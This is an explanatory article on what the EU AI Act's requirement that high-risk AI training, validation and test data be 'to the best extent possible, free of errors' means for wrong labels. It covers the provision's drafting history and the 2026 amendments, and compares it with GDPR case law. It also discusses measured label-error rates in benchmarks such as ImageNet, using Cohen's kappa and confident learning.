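# What "free of errors" can mean for AI training data when labels are often wrong

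## What does the law require, and what is a label error?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including a requirement about data. Most high-risk systems learn from examples, and each example usually comes with an answer, called a label, such as the diagnosis for an X-ray. The people and programs that assign labels make mistakes, and researchers have found many of them even in widely used data sets. A legal duty to keep data free of errors therefore raises the question of what counts as an error.

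### The wording

Article 10(3) of the Act requires the data sets that developers use to train, validate and test a system to be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's "intended purpose". This wording comes from *Article 10*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Those amendments changed other paragraphs of the article but not this one.

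The same page opens with a short summary in which the data sets must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors", without the qualifier "to the best extent possible". The Commission adds that its summaries have no legal force, but anyone who read only the summary would think the rule much stricter than it is. How far the qualifier softens the duty is a difficult question of legal interpretation.

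Article 10(3) does not mention labels, but Recital 67 does. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 67*, the sentence on data quality repeats the criteria of Article 10(3) almost word for word but adds "including the labels" after the list of data sets. Article 10(2) also supports applying these criteria to labels. It requires data governance practices for "annotation, labelling, cleaning" and similar steps, and it requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

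### Who bears the duty

The duty falls on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it is a "deployer", which has other duties. A provider that buys its labels from a contractor is still responsible for them.

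Article 10 covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the two ways a system can become high-risk. The first applies when the AI system is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The second is based on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III.

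Software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays is an example of the first route. The European Commission's draft names medical devices among other products, and the software is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Devices that need no such assessment are not in that category.

A program that ranks job applications is an example of the second. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a recruitment tool may be high-risk where it materially influences the decision, even if a human makes the final choice. A company therefore cannot count on avoiding Article 10 by having a recruiter make the final decision.

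### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, Article 10 binds nobody yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, because the technical standards and the national authorities that providers would need were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring;
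- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices.

This amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text is dated 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date. That cannot be right, because the official text dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

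Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model reached the market before that date. A provider that launches a hiring tool built on badly labelled data in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design after the rules start to apply. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

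Second, not every regulated product will face Article 10 directly. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which now includes machinery. The laws for each sector are supposed to adopt equivalent requirements instead. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 10 does apply to them, but perhaps not for long. The amending law instructs the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it may limit particular requirements, including Article 10, because the product law already gives equal protection. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes a further change, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, to the device rules and to how the Act applies to AI-based devices. The Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public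 health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members have a commercial interest in independent inspections.

### Labels and the three kinds of data

Developers use labelled data for three purposes, and the Act defines each. Training data are for fitting the model's "learnable parameters", the internal numbers that training adjusts. Validation data are for evaluating the trained model and tuning the settings that training does not adjust, such as how long to train. Testing data, or test data, provide an independent check of performance before the system goes on the market.

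A wrong label in training data can teach the model something false. In validation data, it can lead the developer to pick the worse of two versions of the model. In test data, it distorts the measurement of the model's accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, a model that gives the correct answer every time will score 95%, while one that reproduces those 50 mistakes and is otherwise correct will score 100%. Article 10(3) sets the same criteria for all three kinds of data. For high-risk systems that involve no training on data, the criteria apply only to the test data.

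Labels come from several places:

- **Crowd workers.** Developers pay people on an online platform a small sum per item. Often several workers label the same item and the majority answer wins. This suits questions that need no special training, such as whether a photograph shows a bicycle.
- **Experts.** Radiologists label scans and lawyers label contracts. Their time is expensive, so many items get only one opinion. Where two experts differ, discussion or a further expert may settle the matter, which researchers call adjudication.
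- **Extraction from records.** Nobody labels anything afresh. A program searches existing documents, such as radiology reports, billing codes or personnel files, and turns what it finds into labels. It can produce hundreds of thousands of them cheaply.
- **Models.** An existing AI model assigns the labels, sometimes with a person checking a sample.

An "annotator" is any person or model that assigns labels. Many data sets mix these methods, for example by using extracted labels for training and expert labels for testing.

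### Four things called "error"

Suppose a chest X-ray in a training set is labeled "pneumonia", and a critic says the label is wrong. The critic could mean any of four things.

The label may be a slip, where the radiologist saw a clear film but clicked the wrong box. The same radiologist would correct the label on seeing the film again, and nobody would dispute the correction.

A label error may come from extracting the label incorrectly from a correct report. For example, a radiologist may write that there is no sign of pneumonia, but a program that searches the report for the word "pneumonia" records a positive case. A checker can find this error by comparing the label with the report, without knowing how to read an X-ray.

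The item may be ambiguous. For example, the film may show a faint shadow that some competent radiologists would call pneumonia and others would call fluid or an old scar. A second look does not help because the film does not contain enough information to decide, but a further test on the patient might. Without one, the developer can keep a single answer, record that the radiologists disagreed, or drop the film. It is open to dispute whether the single answer is an error.

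Finally, the label may measure the wrong thing. Suppose it comes from the patient's discharge papers. The doctors correctly diagnosed pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a laboratory test, and the program copied the diagnosis without error. But the X-ray, taken early in the illness, shows no sign of pneumonia. The software is supposed to detect whether pneumonia is visible on the X-ray, and the label records only that the patient had the disease.

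Hiring is a starker case of this last kind. A provider that wants to predict which applicants will do a job well may train its model on whom managers hired in the past. Every label can match the personnel files, so an auditor who compared the two would find no errors. But the labels record managers' choices, along with any prejudices behind them, and give little information about how rejected applicants would have performed.

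Article 10(3) uses one word, "errors", for all of these problems. Slips and wrong extractions clearly count as errors, while ambiguous items are the hardest to classify. A label that measures the wrong thing arguably counts too, because the standard is the intended purpose. A provider could reply that such data instead fail the relevance requirement in the same sentence, though the practical result might be much the same. Either way, Article 10(2) requires the provider to formulate an assumption about what the labels measure, and doing so should reveal this kind of mismatch.

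### Random and systematic error

Label errors can also be random or systematic. They are random if the probability that the recorded label *ỹ* differs from the correct label *y* is the same for every item, correct class and annotator, so that knowing these does not help anyone guess which labels are wrong. If the probability varies with at least one of the three, the errors are systematic. They are then partly predictable, and a model can learn them.

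Suppose that 500 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia and that 100 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 50 pneumonia films are labelled "clear" and about 50 clear films are labelled "pneumonia". Nine in ten labels in each group are still right, and a model trained on enough such films will mostly learn the correct pattern. If the 100 errors are instead all pneumonia films from one hospital's portable scanner, labelled "clear", the error rate is still 10%, but the model can learn that films that look like that scanner's are clear. It will then miss pneumonia in patients who need a portable scanner because they are too ill to leave their beds.

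Testing may not reveal the problem either. If the test labels came from the same hospital by the same process, they contain the same mistake, and the model's answer counts as correct each time it repeats that mistake.

The four kinds of error differ in whether they tend to be random or systematic. Slips are often close to random, although a tired or careless annotator will produce clusters of them. Wrong extractions are usually systematic, since a program that misreads a phrase will misread it in every report. Labels that measure the wrong thing nearly always err in a consistent direction. Errors on ambiguous items can be random, if annotators guess, or systematic, if one annotator calls every doubtful film positive. If errors correlate with a patient's sex or an applicant's ethnic origin, another part of Article 10(2) also applies, which requires providers to examine their data for biases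 that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To count wrong labels, one needs the right ones, and often nobody has them. A common substitute is to let two annotators label the same items independently and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can flatter them, however. If a disease is rare, two readers who answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time, whatever is on the films. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond what chance would give, as a share of the most that was possible:

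κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reader kept their own totals of positives and negatives but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the two readers agree less often than chance would predict.

Suppose two readers see 100 cases. Each calls 10 of them positive, and they share 5 of these.

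| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: positive** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Reader A: negative** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 5 + 85 = 90 cases, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would say "positive" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and "negative" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The lower figure fits what a patient would care about, because the readers agree on only 5 of the 15 cases that at least one of them called positive.

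Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. If each reader had called 50 cases positive, and 45 of those had been the same cases, they would again have agreed on 90%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Comparing kappas from data sets with very different shares of positive cases can therefore mislead.

Agreement doesn't show that labels are correct, because two readers who learned the same mistaken rule can reach a kappa of 1. But if every case in the table has one right answer, one of the table's two readers must be wrong in each of the 10 cases where they differ, so at least 10 of their 200 labels are errors. The 90 cases on which they agree may contain more.

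## What does "to the best extent possible" demand of a provider?

No court has interpreted the words "to the best extent possible", because Article 10(3) does not yet apply. The drafting history shows which other wordings the legislators rejected. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required data sets, with no qualifier, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and most of the governments that commented on the sentence thought it unworkable.

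### How the qualifier entered the text

The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate, asked for written comments in October 2021. Replies from seventeen governments appear in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from which the Council removed some passages before releasing it. Ten of the published comments concern paragraph 3. Slovakia called the requirements "unrealistic", and Portugal feared an obligation that would be at least very difficult to fulfil. Only Austria wanted more, asking that the data also be up to date, diverse and inclusive. Several governments offered replacements:

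- Czechia and Belgium wanted "reliable" data instead of data free of errors.
- Denmark wanted a level of accuracy "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", taking account of the state of the art. Estonia kept "free of errors" but added the same two limits.
- Spain wanted providers to take "appropriate measures" to make the data "fairly free of errors".
- Sweden and Finland wanted the data to be "sufficiently" free of errors. Finland commented that the requirement should hold only "to the extent possible and where feasible", which comes closest to the final Act.

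The Commission had already told the governments not to take its sentence literally. Czechia reported that, at workshops on the proposal, the Commission said providers did not have to achieve 100% and should read the paragraph together with Article 8, the system's purpose and its risk management. Denmark reported hearing that error-free data were not the objective. Czechia replied that nobody could tell from the text that "no errors" meant "no relevant errors". A court might give little weight to these second-hand accounts of spoken explanations, but they make it hard to argue that the Commission ever intended a literal rule.

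Slovenia, which chaired the Council at the time, explained in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) that it had run out of time to redraft Articles 8 to 22. The qualifier "to the best extent possible" was in the text by December 2022, when the Council adopted its negotiating position. The Parliament's position of June 2023 instead required data sets, "including the labels", to be "appropriately vetted for errors".

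| Text | Wording on errors | Intended purpose in the same sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "free of errors" | No |
| Council, December 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" | Yes |
| Final Act, 2024 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" | Yes |

The final Act thus combines the Council's qualifier with the Parliament's reference to the purpose. It moves the words "including the labels" to Recital 67. It also drops "vetted", which would have given providers the much simpler duty of checking the data properly, whatever they found.

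### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council amended Article 10 through the Digital Omnibus but did not change the phrase "to the best extent possible". Point 9 of the amending law replaces paragraphs 1 and 6 and deletes paragraph 5. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to paragraph 3, which contains the phrase.

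The deleted paragraph allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a now contains that permission and extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. Paragraphs 1 and 6 changed because they had to refer to the new article.

Article 4a could still matter for labels. A provider that suspects its labels are wrong more often for patients of one ethnic group may need to know the patients' ethnic origin to check. The article permits using that information only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The permission covers bias, so a provider cannot use it for label cleaning in general.

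### Duties of result and duties of process

Lawyers distinguish between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to follow a proper process. A haulier who promises to deliver a crate breaks the promise if the crate does not arrive. A doctor owes a patient proper care rather than a cure, so a patient who stays ill has to show that the treatment fell short of that standard. For duties like the doctor's, the UNIDROIT Principles, a widely used set of model rules for international contracts, define "best efforts" as those a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. The principles do not govern the AI Act, but the definition shows what such a duty usually involves.

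Suppose a provider trains pneumonia software on 100,000 chest X-rays, using labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. A regulator has 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays checked and finds 40 wrong labels. Those errors would be enough to establish a breach of a duty of result, but under a duty of process the regulator must also ask how the provider looked for errors and what it did about those it found.

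Article 10(3) has features of both a duty of result and a duty of process. The words "shall be" describe a state of the data, as in a duty of result, but "to the best extent possible" limits how much of that result the provider owes. The 2026 amendment rewrote Article 4, on teaching staff about AI, as a plain duty of process. Companies must "take measures" but need not "guarantee any specific level" of knowledge. Article 10(3) has no such disclaimer, which suggests that it demands more than a process. This does not settle the question, because the amendment reopened Article 10 for other reasons.

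### Literally no errors

The qualifier "to the best extent possible" rules out a literal reading of "free of errors", under which the provider in the example would have broken the law 40 times in the sample alone. It still allows a strict reading, in which "possible" means anything a provider could physically do, however much time or money it took. Two radiologists could plainly reread all 100,000 films, for example. At two minutes per film each, that would take about 6,700 hours in total, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person.

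The wording gives this version some support. EU data protection law requires "every reasonable step" against inaccurate data, and Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". Article 10(3) contains neither "reasonable" nor "feasible". But a duty with no cost limit would never end, because a third radiologist would find mistakes that the first two missed, and a fourth might find more. Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, and a court would probably apply it here.

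Recital 67 contains a better argument against the strict version. It states that the requirement for complete and error-free data "should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques". Some of these techniques put errors into the data on purpose. In one of them, randomised response, a program flips each yes-or-no label with a known probability *p*, so that nobody who sees a label can be sure of the truth about that patient:

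*p* = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

The number ε (epsilon) sets how much a label may reveal, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 2, *p* is about 0.12, and the program would flip about 12,000 of the 100,000 labels. That is three times the error rate the regulator found in the example. These errors are random in the sense defined earlier, because every label has the same chance of being flipped. The developer also knows the rate and can correct for it in training. Spain asked in 2021 for a similar exception for differential privacy, the mathematical framework this technique belongs to.

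The recital shows that the legislators accepted a large number of avoidable errors where those errors served another aim of EU law. It does not excuse mistakes unrelated to privacy, and the provider must still meet the separate requirement that the finished system be accurate enough.

### The best that accepted methods allow

Article 8(1) sets a more workable limit. Providers must comply with all the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, while taking into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Denmark's comments, a second paper in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) file, reproduce the 2021 version of Article 8, which did not mention the state of the art. The phrase appeared only in Article 9, on risk management. Moving it to Article 8 extended it to the data requirements, much as Estonia and Denmark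 had wanted.

On this reading, the provider must do what competent developers know how to do. Whether 40 wrong labels in 1,000 are acceptable then depends mostly on the kind of errors they are. Suppose 30 of them come from reports with the phrase "no longer any sign of pneumonia", which the program counted as a positive finding. A developer who compared a few hundred labels with their reports would notice the pattern and could correct the program in an afternoon, so a provider that left those errors in would not have met the standard. Suppose instead that all 40 films show faint shadows on which radiologists disagree. No accepted method can settle those labels from the films alone, and the provider may have done all that the law requires if it dealt with the disagreement sensibly.

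Denmark also complained in 2021 that it did not know what the "generally acknowledged state of the art" meant, and the Act still does not define the phrase. "Generally acknowledged" suggests methods that practitioners have accepted, so a provider need not adopt a technique that appeared in a research paper last month. But it need not mean common practice. Checking extracted labels would still be a well-known method even if most companies in a field never did it. Harmonised standards should eventually make the term more definite.

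What is possible also changes as tools improve. Comparing 100,000 labels with 100,000 reports once took people months, but an AI model can now do a first pass cheaply. Errors that a provider could be excused for missing in 2021 may count against a system launched in 2028.

A more serious weakness is that the state of the art may be poor. If no known method produces good labels for some task, a provider could follow best practice and still end up with data that nobody should use. Article 10(2) partly covers this case by requiring providers to identify data shortcomings that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The provider may have to offer a narrower product or no product at all.

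### Good enough for the intended purpose

The sentence ends with "in view of the intended purpose". In English, this phrase could apply to "complete" alone. The German version, which is equally authentic, puts it at the start of the list, so it applies to every criterion, including freedom from errors. An error would then count only if it matters for what the system is supposed to do, which is close to the "no relevant errors" that Czechia wanted the Commission to write down.

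The assessment of the 40 labels depends on the software's purpose. If the software only decides which films a radiologist reads first, a pneumonia film wrongly labelled "clear" might teach it to put a similar patient lower in the queue. If the software clears films that no doctor will then read, the same mistake could leave a patient untreated. The provider sets the purpose and is allowed to choose a less ambitious one to suit limited data. But it cannot state that purpose in its documentation and market the software for more, because the Act's definition of "intended purpose" includes what the provider says in promotional and sales material.

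Some providers might go further and argue that errors in the training data don't matter if the finished system works well. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. If the pneumonia software passes its tests, these providers might say, the 4% of training labels that are wrong are no cause for concern.

A system's accuracy does not by itself show that its training data is acceptable, for two reasons. First, Articles 10 and 15 set separate requirements, and Article 8 requires compliance with both. If accuracy were enough, Article 10(3) would add nothing for training data. Second, the accuracy figure depends on the test labels, which will contain the same mistakes as the training labels if the same program extracted both. Good test results are useful evidence only once the provider has shown by some other means that the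 test labels are sound.

The drafting history supports this reading. Denmark's wording would have made fitness for purpose the only test, without mentioning errors. The legislators kept "free of errors" and added a reference to the purpose. Courts treat rejected proposals as weak evidence, but the final text also supports the view that purpose helps to decide what an error is and that the provider must still remove the errors it can.

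### A documented process

On the reading most favorable to providers, a provider complies if it has followed and recorded a sound procedure for finding errors. Much of the Act fits this reading. Article 17 requires written procedures for data operations, including "data labelling". Under Article 11, technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider must also be able to prove compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request.

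But documenting errors in the labels does not correct them. A provider could sample its films, find the misread phrase, write a careful report on it and then train the software on the uncorrected data. The Parliament's wording, "appropriately vetted for errors," might have allowed that. The adopted wording does not, and the provider's own report would be the best evidence of the breach. A purely procedural duty would also largely repeat the data governance rules in Article 10(2).

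Without records, even a provider that did excellent work will struggle to show that it could not have removed the remaining errors. The wording therefore seems to fit none of the four readings alone. It most naturally describes a duty about the data themselves, limited by what accepted methods can achieve. The system's purpose helps to determine what counts as an error, and the provider has to document its work. It is still unclear how expensive a correction must be before "possible" no longer requires it.

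### The accuracy principle in data protection law

EU courts have more experience with a similar rule. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "accurate". Those who process it must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct any that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act whenever training data relate to identifiable people, as many medical and personnel records do.

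The leading case on accuracy, *Nowak* (2017), concerns exam marking, which is very like labelling. It was decided under the law that preceded the GDPR. A trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked for his marked script, and the Court of Justice of the EU held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It added that wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because a script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day. The data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the comments failed to record what the examiner thought.

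For X-ray labels, this reasoning distinguishes recording mistakes from disputed opinions. A label is inaccurate if it belongs to another patient or misstates the radiologist's report. If it faithfully records the radiologist's opinion, it is accurate at least as a record of that opinion, even when other radiologists disagree. Sweden made a related point about the AI Act in 2021, when it warned that developers may need "dirty" data to build systems that detect hate speech. A post that is misspelt and false is still an accurate example of the posts such a system will have to process.

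In *Deldits* (2025), the court again tied accuracy to purpose. Hungary had registered a refugee, a transgender man, as female. The court held that an authority must correct data on a person's gender identity if they are inaccurate for the purpose of the register. If the purpose was to identify him, the relevant fact would be the gender he lived in, not the one assigned to him at birth. An entry can therefore match an official record and still be inaccurate because it records the wrong thing. The hiring labels discussed earlier raise a similar problem.

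The analogy is limited because the GDPR's accuracy principle protects the person the data describe, whereas Article 10(3) mainly protects the people on whom the system will be used. In the earlier example, the diagnosis copied from discharge papers gives the patient no grounds for complaint, but it may still be a bad label for software that reads X-rays.

Another GDPR judgment suggests how courts might deal with proof. After hackers took the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that the theft alone did not prove the agency's security measures inadequate. But the agency, not the people affected, had to prove its measures adequate. The case concerned security, not accuracy, but if courts take the same approach to Article 10(3), a wrong label alone will not prove a breach, and the provider will have to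 explain why it is there.

### Which criticisms still apply

Much of the academic criticism concerns the 2021 wording. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that the demand for error-free and complete data seemed steep, because real data sets are often far from either. They added that data sets had to meet this demand only "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. At that time, these qualifiers appeared in Recital 44 but not in Article 10(3).

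While only a recital qualified the duty, providers had a weak defence, because the Court of Justice has long held that nobody can use a recital to depart from the articles of a law. Readers who rely on papers about the draft may still think only a recital qualifies the duty, but that has been wrong since the Act was adopted in 2024.

Fiazza, writing with medical robotics in mind, objected that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill", and pointed to rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases. Liza quotes and builds on this objection in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final wording partly addresses it, because rare cases mainly make data incomplete and the qualifier covers completeness too. A provider therefore no longer breaks the law merely by lacking data that nobody could collect. Providers can still reasonably complain that the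 law does not specify when they have done enough.

Liza's own argument about errors still holds. Some models learn from data that no human has labelled, such as large collections of text, and Liza asks what "error" could mean there. A web page that contains a false statement may be a good example of written English. The reference to the intended purpose helps a little, because a false dosage in a medical text clearly matters to a system that advises on dosages, but it does not give a provider a way to count the errors in a billion pages.

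Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, still quoted the Commission's version in November 2023, when the Council and the Parliament had both proposed softer ones. Their charge that the data criteria are unrealistic applies to that version, as does their warning that a demand for "perfect" data could deter investment. Three of their other arguments apply to the Act as it stands:

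- Nobody can judge whether data are free of errors without a good idea of the truth.
- Errors that push a model's outputs in one direction differ from errors that merely make them less precise. Article 10(3) does not separate the two.
- Data go stale. A label can be correct when a radiologist assigns it and wrong after doctors revise the definition of the disease.

Kretschmer and colleagues also argue that collecting fresh data and retraining a model can cost the developer more than it gains, even when society as a whole would benefit. A provider that judged the "best extent possible" by its own budget would tend to stop cleaning too early, because patients and job applicants bear much of the harm from the remaining errors. This is a good reason for courts to be wary of accepting cost as an excuse. The paper proposes relying more on liability, so that firms pay when their systems break the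 law and have to know which data went into those systems.

### What a breach would cost

The Commission's 2021 draft set fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of Article 10, which contained the requirement that Slovakia called unrealistic. These were the highest fines in the proposal, and they also applied to the use of banned AI systems.

The Act as adopted is milder. Article 16 obliges providers to make sure their systems meet the requirements, including those on data, and Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching that obligation at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading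 information is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1%. A provider that knows of thousands of wrong labels but certifies to a regulator that its data is clean could commit both offences.

Authorities have the right to access the training, validation and testing data, so they can check the labels themselves. They can also order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Such an order could hurt a company with one product more than a fine would. When setting a fine, authorities must consider whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and what technical and organisational measures it had taken. A careful process may therefore lower the fine even if it did not prevent the breach.

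## How many labels in widely used benchmarks are wrong?

If a provider must achieve what accepted methods allow, the usual quality of labels matters. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, the public test sets developers use to compare their models, because researchers have probably checked them for mistakes more thoroughly than most companies have checked their own data. Article 10 covers a benchmark only if a provider uses it for a high-risk system.

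Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the first systematic count of label errors across many benchmarks in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten data sets of images, text and sound. One data set holds 50 million drawings, too many to check by hand, so they used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious labels and then paid people to judge them.

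### How confident learning works

Confident learning looks for labels that a model confidently disagrees with. In this study the search and the review took four steps:

1. **Predict.** A model gives each item a probability for every class. It must not have trained on that item, because it could then simply reproduce the label, mistake included. Researchers therefore often split the data into parts, train on all but one, and predict the labels of the part they left out.
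2. **Estimate a joint table.** For every pair of classes *i* and *j*, the table gives the share *Q*ᵢⱼ of items that carry the label *i* but truly belong to *j*. Nobody knows the true classes, so confident predictions stand in for them. Roughly, a photograph labelled "cheetah" counts as a tiger if the model gives "tiger" at least the probability it gives, on average, to photographs labelled "tiger".
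3. **Rank the suspects.** Each item gets a margin, which is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The items with the lowest margins are the suspects.
4. **Review.** Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small paid tasks, judge each suspect. They say whether the given label fits, the model's preferred label fits, both fit or neither does. The label counts as wrong if fewer than three of the five say that it fits.

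The table determines how many suspects there are. Its diagonal holds the correct labels, so the estimated error rate is

ρ = 1 − Σ *Q*ᵢᵢ

and a data set of *n* items should contain about ρ*n* errors. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 46% are tigers labelled "tiger" and 48% are cheetahs labelled "cheetah". Then ρ is 0.06, and the 60 photographs with the lowest margins go to the reviewers. A photograph labelled "cheetah" to which the model gives 0.05 for "cheetah" and 0.90 for "tiger" has a margin of −0.85 and would be near the top of the list.

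The workers judged all the suspect labels in eight of the data sets, and a random sample of them in the two largest, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews.

| Data set | Content | Suspects judged wrong | Estimated share of all labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
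| Caltech-256 | photographs | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

The middle column shows why human review matters. On MNIST, a provider that let the software overwrite every suspect label would have made 85 correct labels wrong while replacing 15 incorrect ones.

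### Why 3.3% is a minimum

The workers saw only the suspects, so they did not count wrong labels that matched the model's prediction. To estimate how many they missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them suspects and half drawn at random from the rest. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the suspects and 16% of the other images. Since 89% of ImageNet's images were not suspects, the missed errors amount to about 14% of the whole set. Adding the errors among the suspects brings the total to nearly 20%.

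That figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. In more than half of the "wrong" images that were not among the suspected errors, the given label fitted but so did another, for example because the photograph showed two objects. Excluding such cases, the experts' rates imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

Two complete relabellings of the same 50,000 images put the share of wrong labels between 9% and 20%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the original labels with these boxes and found 11.1% of the labels wrong, counting a label as right if it named any of the boxed objects. An older relabelling, in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, puts the rate at 15.7%. The two relabellings agree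 on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so neither can be assumed correct.

Confident learning can also miss systematic errors, a weakness that more reviewers cannot fix. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class, and it uses predictions from a model trained on the same kind of labels. If the errors are systematic, the model learns them and the method does not flag them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) measured the effect on a benchmark of scanned document pages, which seven annotators reviewed over about two years. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated the error rate at 2.0% to 6.0% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. A provider that relied on it alone could report a low error rate in good faith and leave most of the mistakes in place.

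### What would it mean to correct ImageNet?

Of ImageNet's 50,000 labels, confident learning flagged 5,440. The workers upheld 2,524 of these and judged 2,916 wrong, but a majority agreed on a replacement for only 1,428. The other 1,488 fall into three groups:

- For 597 images, both the given label and the model's suggestion fitted.
- For 293 images, neither fitted.
- For 598 images, no answer won a majority.

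When both labels fit an image, the original label is true but incomplete. Correcting it means allowing several labels per image, which changes the task from naming the object to listing the objects. A provider could instead keep the single label and specify that the system should name the most prominent object, but someone would then have to decide which object that is.

If neither label fits, a reviewer can look through the remaining 998 classes but may find that none fits. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled the images of 625 ImageNet classes and found that about 5% showed nothing that any ImageNet class describes. For such an image, the developer has to add a class, allow an answer such as "none of these", or delete the image.

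The 598 images without a majority may need better-informed reviewers, or they may have no single right answer.

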